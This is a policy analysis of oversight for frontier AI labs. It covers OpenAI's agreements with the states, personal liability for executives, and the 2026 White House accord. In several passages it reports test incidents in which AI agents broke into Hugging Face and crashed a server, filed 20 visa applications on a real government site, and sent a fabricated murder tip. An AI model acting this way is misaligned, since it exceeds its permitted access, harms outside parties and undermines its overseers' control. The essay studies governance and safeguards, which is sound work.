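Oppenheimer's wartime mandate had left him most of the technical choices at Los Alamos, but it did not protect him when he advised the government afterwards. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, which he chaired, recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman decided to go ahead anyway.

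Four years later, a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and sent him a list of 24 charges. Most concerned his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, whom the government had known about for years. One concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and in it the AEC claimed that he had discouraged other scientists from working on the bomb.

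A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The AEC called the hearing an inquiry, but its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had hired an experienced prosecutor. The prosecutor and the board read secret FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's telephone, overheard him talking to his lawyers and passed what it learned to Strauss.

The board had some reason for concern, because Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend's suggestion that scientists might pass information to the Soviet Union. By two votes to one, the board found him loyal but recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June the AEC's commissioners voted four to one against restoring it. The majority said they based their decision on his character and associations, not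 on his opinions about the hydrogen bomb.

The Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance a day before it would have expired with his contract. The physicist Isidor Rabi had told the hearing board of a simpler answer, saying, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." Vannevar Bush, who had headed the wartime research office, warned that the charges could look like an attempt to try a man for holding strong opinions.

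In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision, saying the AEC had broken its own rules in a flawed process.

It is hard to measure how many experts the hearing made more cautious. Many continued to advise the government, and in 1957 President Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists into the White House. But anyone who opposed a popular weapon now knew that the government could re-examine their old friendships. A government that depends on AI experts could reduce this fear by barring the use of their advice as evidence in security cases, while keeping the right to end their appointments.

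### Why OpenAI's board could not get rid of Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They had a clear legal right to do so. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its investors had no vote. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

Altman was back in charge within five days. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had invested billions of dollars in it, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had a financial interest, because investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also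 signed. When Altman returned, three of the four directors lost their seats.

Altman had more real power than the board, despite its formal authority, because the staff would follow him. The directors had also prepared badly. They named one interim chief executive on Friday and another on Sunday, and they gave staff deciding whether to stay no clear account of what Altman had done wrong. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that he had withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

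In March 2024, a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, and that his conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the old board had not foreseen how much the dismissal would destabilise the company. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check these conclusions. Staff could also threaten to leave if a minister or regulator tried to dismiss the head of a laboratory, even if the law gave that official strong powers.

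### OpenAI's agreements with two states

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because it was a Delaware nonprofit with assets in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The two states used this leverage to obtain commitments about how the company would be run.

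The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.

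The committee must also have an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, under a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company. This right could cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

The attorney general gets information and time to act, but no veto. Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own power to appoint directors, or a move out of California. He can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense. Material changes to the safety committee's authority also require advance notice, but the text sets no number of days.

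The agreement contains no schedule of fines. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorneys general also have their ordinary powers over charities. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the nonprofit's directors kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons.

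Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit owned 26 per cent of the shares in October 2025, so a removal it opposed would have needed the votes of about 90 per cent of the other shares.

The nonprofit's independence is a bigger problem. By October 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. Six votes make a majority, so the other two would have needed the support of at least four of those nine to replace a company director. The agreement's main safeguard against this conflict of interest is annual training on the directors' duties to each board.

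### How well OpenAI has complied

Not For Private Gain (September 2026) compared the agreements with OpenAI's publicly known conduct. The table gives some of its ratings.

| Commitment | Critics' rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face break-in and other incidents |
| Safety committee can halt releases | Compliant | It had formally asked for two delays |
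| Company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| Most company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Several have business ties to OpenAI |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | Deadline in late October |
| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | Presumed compliant | Nothing about them is public |

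OpenAI met the deadline for the second director by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September. He is one of 11 directors and also joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

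The evidence on the safety committee is mixed. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. But Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a security test on 27 June, advised that stopping the test "was not required", and resumed such tests three days after the agents crashed a server. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee, whose members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own.

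The mission may be too vague to enforce. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when the mission does not mention it. The mission's wording does omit safety, but the agreement also commits the company to publishing the OpenAI Charter, whose principles include long-term safety. The Delaware release describes the mission as including safe development, which would help a state that went to court.

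OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, gave a different account at the same trial, testifying that the company ensures safety and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That reasonably describes where the researchers work, but it fits poorly with a nonprofit committee that can overrule the company on releases. LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reports that OpenAI did not reply when CalMatters asked in October 2025 for details of how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

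OpenAI did answer a related complaint in September 2026, when the Midas Project accused it of not publishing risk ratings that one of its own frameworks required. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the company replied that it complies with California's SB 53 and publishes its results in its model documentation and safety frameworks. OpenAI also said that the Preparedness Framework, an older document it had used to assess the models, remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

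California's November lawsuit suggests that regular meetings have not given the state enough information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's claims, and OpenAI says it has cooperated. The complaint names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants, but its title page does not mention the 2025 agreement.

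California also has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI's first promise in the agreement is to keep its headquarters in the state. The Los Angeles Times reports that investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. The state sued anyway, but a future attorney general who wanted to protect that income could ask fewer questions at the quarterly meetings.

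### Personal duties for executives

The two agreements bind organisations. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, lets regulators penalise individuals as well. A parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers escaped blame for the financial crisis because nobody could establish who had been responsible for what.

A bank must now give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and regulators must approve the person before they take the job. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in the same position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Parliament originally required managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped that rule before the regime began.

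Carlos Abarca's case shows what reasonable steps can mean. He was the chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its accounts to a new computer system in April 2018 and locked many customers out. Regulators found that he had accepted a supplier's assurances of its readiness too easily. They fined him £81,620 in 2023, after fining the bank £48.65 million. An AI laboratory executive who accepted a team's assurance that a test environment was secure, without asking how the team knew, could face a similar finding.

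Few cases have ended in penalties. By one count, the Financial Conduct Authority had opened 34 investigations into senior managers by about the end of 2020, and only one had led to a penalty. In that case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2025 a tribunal also upheld his ban from senior jobs in finance because he had let the bank mislead regulators about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

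The regime can change behaviour without many punishments if managers take more care in advance. When the Bank of England's supervisory arm evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. But firms have reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. The government has since decided the regime is too cumbersome, and in July 2025 it proposed halving its administrative burden.

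Better evidence that personal liability matters comes from nineteenth-century New England. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers who could be personally liable for their banks' losses. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Bankers who risked their whole family's wealth were evidently more careful. *For Richer, for Poorer* does not examine whether they were also more likely to hide their mistakes.

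Proposals for AI have borrowed parts of the British approach. A bill by Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, would make companies that develop or use AI appoint a responsible officer. The EU's code of practice asks developers to assign responsibility for major risks at each level of the company, but sets no personal penalties. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 originally required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

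A fuller version for frontier laboratories would name the people in charge of approving releases, securing model weights, monitoring internal agents and reporting incidents. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, an investigator would know whom to ask about a decision like the one made on 27 June. The main danger is that a chief executive could assign the riskiest duties to a subordinate with little power. The law could prevent this by making the chief executive responsible for giving each named person enough authority and staff.

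Fines on the British scale would do little to deter a founder. If a founder owned 1 per cent of a laboratory worth $1 trillion, and an early release raised its value by 0.5 per cent, the founder would gain $50 million. If the chance of being fined were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh that gain. Losing unvested shares or being banned from the industry would be a stronger deterrent, but courts would rightly demand good evidence before imposing these penalties.

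### How Chinese authorities bind founders

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in a speech. He controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to sell shares worth more than $34 billion. On 2 November regulators summoned him and two Ant executives. The next day, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, two days before trading was due to begin.

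Chinese regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its market position, and fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan in 2023. Ant announced in January 2023 that Ma's share of the votes would fall from more than half to about 6 per cent. When it bought back shares later that year, it valued itself at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020. New lending rules and a weaker market explain part of the fall in value.

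Other parts of the story rest on unnamed sources or guesswork. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi Jinping personally ordered the sale to stop. Ma did not appear in public for nearly three months after the speech, and no official explained why. The regulators also had a reason to act that was unrelated to the speech. Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans while banks and other investors carried nearly all the risk. In February 2025 Ma sat in the front row at a meeting between Xi and business leaders.

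Chinese law allows the authorities to stop people from leaving the country on national security grounds. What they have done to AI staff is known mainly from the press:

- In February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.
- In March 2025 *The Information* reported that some employees of DeepSeek had handed over their passports to its parent company.
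- In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they reviewed its sale to Meta.

These reports do not show how many people face such limits or whether they have any right of appeal. China's special management shares give state investors a vote or veto inside a company, but a travel ban restricts the founder directly and requires no shares. A ban may keep expertise in the country, at least for a time, but it also gives ambitious researchers a reason to start their next company abroad and those who stay a reason to say what officials want to hear.

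### Fear, loyalty and bad news

Fear gave managers in the Soviet bomb project a reason to hide mistakes, and fines can have the same effect. Suppose an executive discovers a serious flaw in a model, and a regulator fines anyone responsible for such a flaw $1 million. If the regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding the flaw unaided, the expected cost of staying silent is only $200,000. The regulator would have to add a penalty of more than $4 million for concealment to make reporting cheaper. With a $10 million fine, the extra penalty would have to exceed $40 million.

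The harsher the punishment for a mistake, the harsher the punishment for hiding it must be. A ruler who already threatens people with prison or death for failure can add little to deter concealment. If a regulator reduces or waives the fine for mistakes that are reported promptly, a much smaller penalty for hiding them can encourage people to report. There should be exceptions for recklessness, because otherwise a laboratory could take any risk and reduce or avoid the fine by reporting it.

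Loyalty to a leader can also make oversight harder. OpenAI's staff stood by Altman before they knew why the board had dismissed him, and Rickover's allies in Congress protected him for decades. Both men had earned much of that support by being good at their jobs, which makes it harder for an overseer to tell whether the organisation needs the leader or merely prefers him. A board can test this by putting a deputy in full charge for a few weeks each year, while the leader is away and cannot step in. If safety decisions stall or staff conceal problems until the leader returns, the board finds out before a crisis.

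A board or regulator that intends to remove a leader should have a successor ready who understands the work and whom the staff know. It should explain its reasons to employees on the first day, with as much evidence as the law allows, and promise to protect their pay and shares. A rival could still hire the dismissed leader and anyone willing to follow, but employees would be less likely to leave if they understood the decision and did not stand to lose money.

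A founder removed from office may also keep their shareholder votes. British law requires anyone who wants to control 10 per cent or more of a bank to get regulators' approval first, and regulators can object to someone they consider unfit. A law for frontier developers would need a similar test for controlling owners. Otherwise, a founder regulators had barred from running a laboratory could still help elect the directors who appoint the next chief executive.

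## Checking an arrangement: the White House accord as a worked example

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware set out specific duties, so critics could compare the company's conduct with each one. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies but fits on one page, so critics have much less to compare. They can still find out how much of the arrangement exists by asking for a few facts that anyone could check.

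### Four marks of a real answer

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every laboratory to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? They expect many laboratories to reply with fluent statements of support, so they would accept an answer only if it contained four things:

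- a named person with the authority to decide, not a committee or a job title;
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that nobody has done either.

Suppose a laboratory names the manager who has decided on all its releases since March. It also reports that staff challenged 12 of her 40 decisions, that she changed three, and that in May an outside evaluator watched engineers halt a training run within 20 minutes. An investigator could check each of these claims, whereas "We have robust processes and take safety seriously" contains no such details.

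The claims would not show that her decisions were good. The four marks test whether outsiders can check an arrangement, not whether it works. Three of the paper's authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if laboratories adopt the idea.

### Time to build and time to check

To answer the question about speed, a laboratory would publish, for each new generation of its models, how long it took from the start of training until the model was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand.

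Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the comparison only as a warning sign. An adequate review may take longer than training, and a short one may be excellent or superficial. A laboratory can also make its building time look shorter by counting from a later start date. They are more concerned with "review debt", which builds up when a laboratory moves on to the next model before anyone has properly assessed the problems in the last one.

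This backlog of reviews can grow even when checking a model takes less time than building it. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to build a model and an outside team takes four months to check it. If the laboratory works on several models at once and releases one every three months, it will have released eight after two years, but the team will have finished reviewing only five. The review of the eighth will end 11 months after its release. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, though each review would still end a month after the next model came out. The paper therefore recommends that laboratories publish a rule for which checks they must complete before taking the next step.

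### What the companies signed

Six executives signed the accord with President Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

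- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and that keep them from hacking or getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any faults;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

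The promise about controls has the right scope. It covers training as well as release, and it includes unintended access to other systems even if nobody is hurt. It would therefore apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which a Californian official said fell below the reporting threshold in that state's law.

The promises about independence are weaker. The accord does not say who chooses the auditor or whether anyone outside the company will see the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. An independent board committee may also have little protection at a company whose founder has enough votes to replace the directors, as at Meta.

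The signatories will meet regularly to write standards themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its three other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Pentagon; and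 Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and that nothing released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, which ends on 12 February 2027. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

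CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are in charge of carrying out the accord. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.

The Force's first case arose a week before it had a charter. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them, and the model had not hacked the department's systems. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) also recounts how a model that could not use a practice version of a government form found the real website and submitted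 the form there. Anthropic did not say which agency received it.

On 9 October the Force told all AI companies that promptly disclosing such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". But the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, which relays a report by the American news site Axios.

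Anthropic published its own report that evening. According to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026), the company said it would cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring reliably caught this kind of behaviour. That was a substantial restriction, but Anthropic had contacted officials before the warning, so it is hard to know whether the warning had any effect.

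Another incident that Anthropic disclosed shows how much a reporting rule could achieve. On 18 July a Claude model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it through a website in Philadelphia, where a spam filter caught it. PJ Media reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. A rule requiring immediate reports would have shortened that delay by only nine days, because Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72.

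Michael's committee is to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's safeguards). Regular searches of companies' own records would do more to shorten a delay like the one in Philadelphia.

### The December milestones

Members of the Force met representatives of all six companies on 3 December and set the accord's first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the White House's account:

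- By 31 December 2026, the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting their internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they committed to having minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Anthropic and OpenAI may meet part of the December deadline with evaluators who already have access, because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". A company without an auditor or evaluator could sign a contract in the 28 days it has, but the auditor would then have only a month to examine anything before the board committee met, and the committee might have little to review beyond management's plans.

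The wording about the board review is also the weakest, since a company can aim to hold a meeting and not hold it. The Force's 120-day term ends 12 days after the January deadline, which leaves little time to check the results unless Trump extends the term.

### Scoring the arrangement

The table scores the accord and the Force together as they stood in early December 2026. "Present" means a safeguard is in effect and outsiders can check it. "Promised" means someone has publicly committed to providing it, and "absent" means nobody has done so.

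| Task | Score | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Promised | Four layers of control; minimum standards due on 31 January | Capability thresholds, and a list of decisions that need the state's consent |
| Information | Promised | Companies told to report incidents; Michael's committee is designing a system | A definition of an incident, a deadline in days, and a public count |
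| Independence | Promised | Auditor due on 31 December; board review planned by 31 January | Rules on who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor |
| Stop power | Absent | The accord contains none; officials improvised one in June | A named official, a published trigger and a test |
| Consequences | Absent | Neither the accord nor the October warning names a penalty | A penalty, and an agency with a duty to seek it |
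| Checks on the state | Absent | The Force answers to the president and his chief of staff | Regular reports to Congress, and a way for companies to appeal |

Of the four marks, the arrangement does best on dates. It has named people on the government's side, but the accord does not name the person at each company who decides whether a model goes ahead. It contains no number that an outsider could follow, such as how many faults the auditors found. Nobody has tested a stop under the accord or said publicly that it has none. The accord also doesn't ask companies to publish how long they take to build and check their models.

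The accord's lack of a stop power is a fair criticism, even though the one-page pledge was not meant to create one. The government stopped Anthropic's models in June, and the accord does not settle when it may do so again. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had never before used the export power it relied on. Experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use the models remotely and the export rules do not control remote access.

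A person close to Anthropic also said that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release before the Commerce Department stopped it three days after launch. An accord that bound both sides could have required officials to explain what had changed.

### What the FTC could enforce

Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any AI wrongdoing, CNA reports. The FTC's main power comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Breaking a voluntary promise is not illegal in itself, but it can become deception if a company misleads customers about something that affects their choices.

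The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary schemes before. Companies joined Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data from Europe to the United States, voluntarily, but the FTC could act against any that joined and then broke the rules. The FTC could compare a company's conduct with detailed principles and yearly certifications, whereas the accord gives it much less to compare that conduct with.

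If a laboratory advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. A case would be harder to make against a company that called its controls "robust" and then suffered a break-in, because the company could say it had honestly believed they were. A company that said it aimed to hold a board meeting by a certain date and missed it would hardly have broken a promise. The FTC could also call a practice unfair even without a promise, but it would have to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh.

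A first violation of section 5 usually ends in an order about future conduct, without a civil penalty. If the company breaks the order, it can owe about $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. A year-long failure would cost about $19 million, which a company of Anthropic's size takes in every two and a half hours. The total can be much higher with many violations. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 privacy order, a sum the FTC could seek only because it already had the order.

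Ferguson would also face a conflict, because he chairs the FTC and helps lead the Force. He might have to accuse a company of breaking an accord that the president signed and praised.

The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. According to the National Law Review (2026), the task force will develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on judging companies' compliance measures. It can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they bring charges, which may slow cases and give companies' lawyers another chance to argue against the charges.

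### Is it a reasonable start?

The strongest argument for the accord is its speed. Its December deadline falls 93 days after the signing, while the audits Illinois requires will not begin until 2028. Officials also got the companies to agree without a lawsuit or a long fight in Congress. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

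Officials may also learn what to require before they write it into law. Clayton has pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry, and the accord says it may make sense to codify its steps "over time". This could work if officials see what the first auditors find, such as which tests reveal real faults and which waste time. However, under the accord the auditors report to the companies' boards, and it does not mention sending their reports to the government.

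Banking offers a precedent for starting by agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the clearing house that served New York's banks before the Federal Reserve. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house inspected the bank and published the results. It could suspend or expel a bank that failed inspection, and the law later took over much of this work. But banks needed the clearing house to settle their payments cheaply, while an AI company that left the accord would lose some goodwill in Washington but no service it needs. Agreeing to punish a member would also increase the six companies' antitrust risk.

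An earlier AI pledge has a mixed record. In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. A year later, *MIT Technology Review* found progress on testing models with simulated attacks, on cybersecurity and on marking AI-generated content, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. More work remained on publicly reporting what the systems could do and on giving outsiders ways to report problems. FedScoop cautions that the companies may have made some of this progress without the pledge. When it asked 16 signatories in late 2024 whether they would keep their commitments under the next president, only a handful said they would.

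Critics think the new accord has the same weakness. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing when hacking incidents will do more harm as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, says that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers will reduce the danger. He is right that the accord doesn't change the race. It doesn't require any company to slow down, and it doesn't cover developers that didn't sign.

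Congress could fill some of these gaps. Crowell & Moring says the FRONTIER Act contains many of the accord's principles, including independent evaluation, and as a law it would bind companies that have not signed the accord. Like Senator Sanders's plan for public shareholdings, the bill will lapse on 3 January if Congress has not passed it. The new Democratic majority could reintroduce it, but El Cronista reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, so he would probably veto it. Congress can hold hearings without his signature. In February a committee could ask each of the six companies who decides on its releases, when its auditor started work, how many faults the auditor has found, and when anyone last tested a stop.
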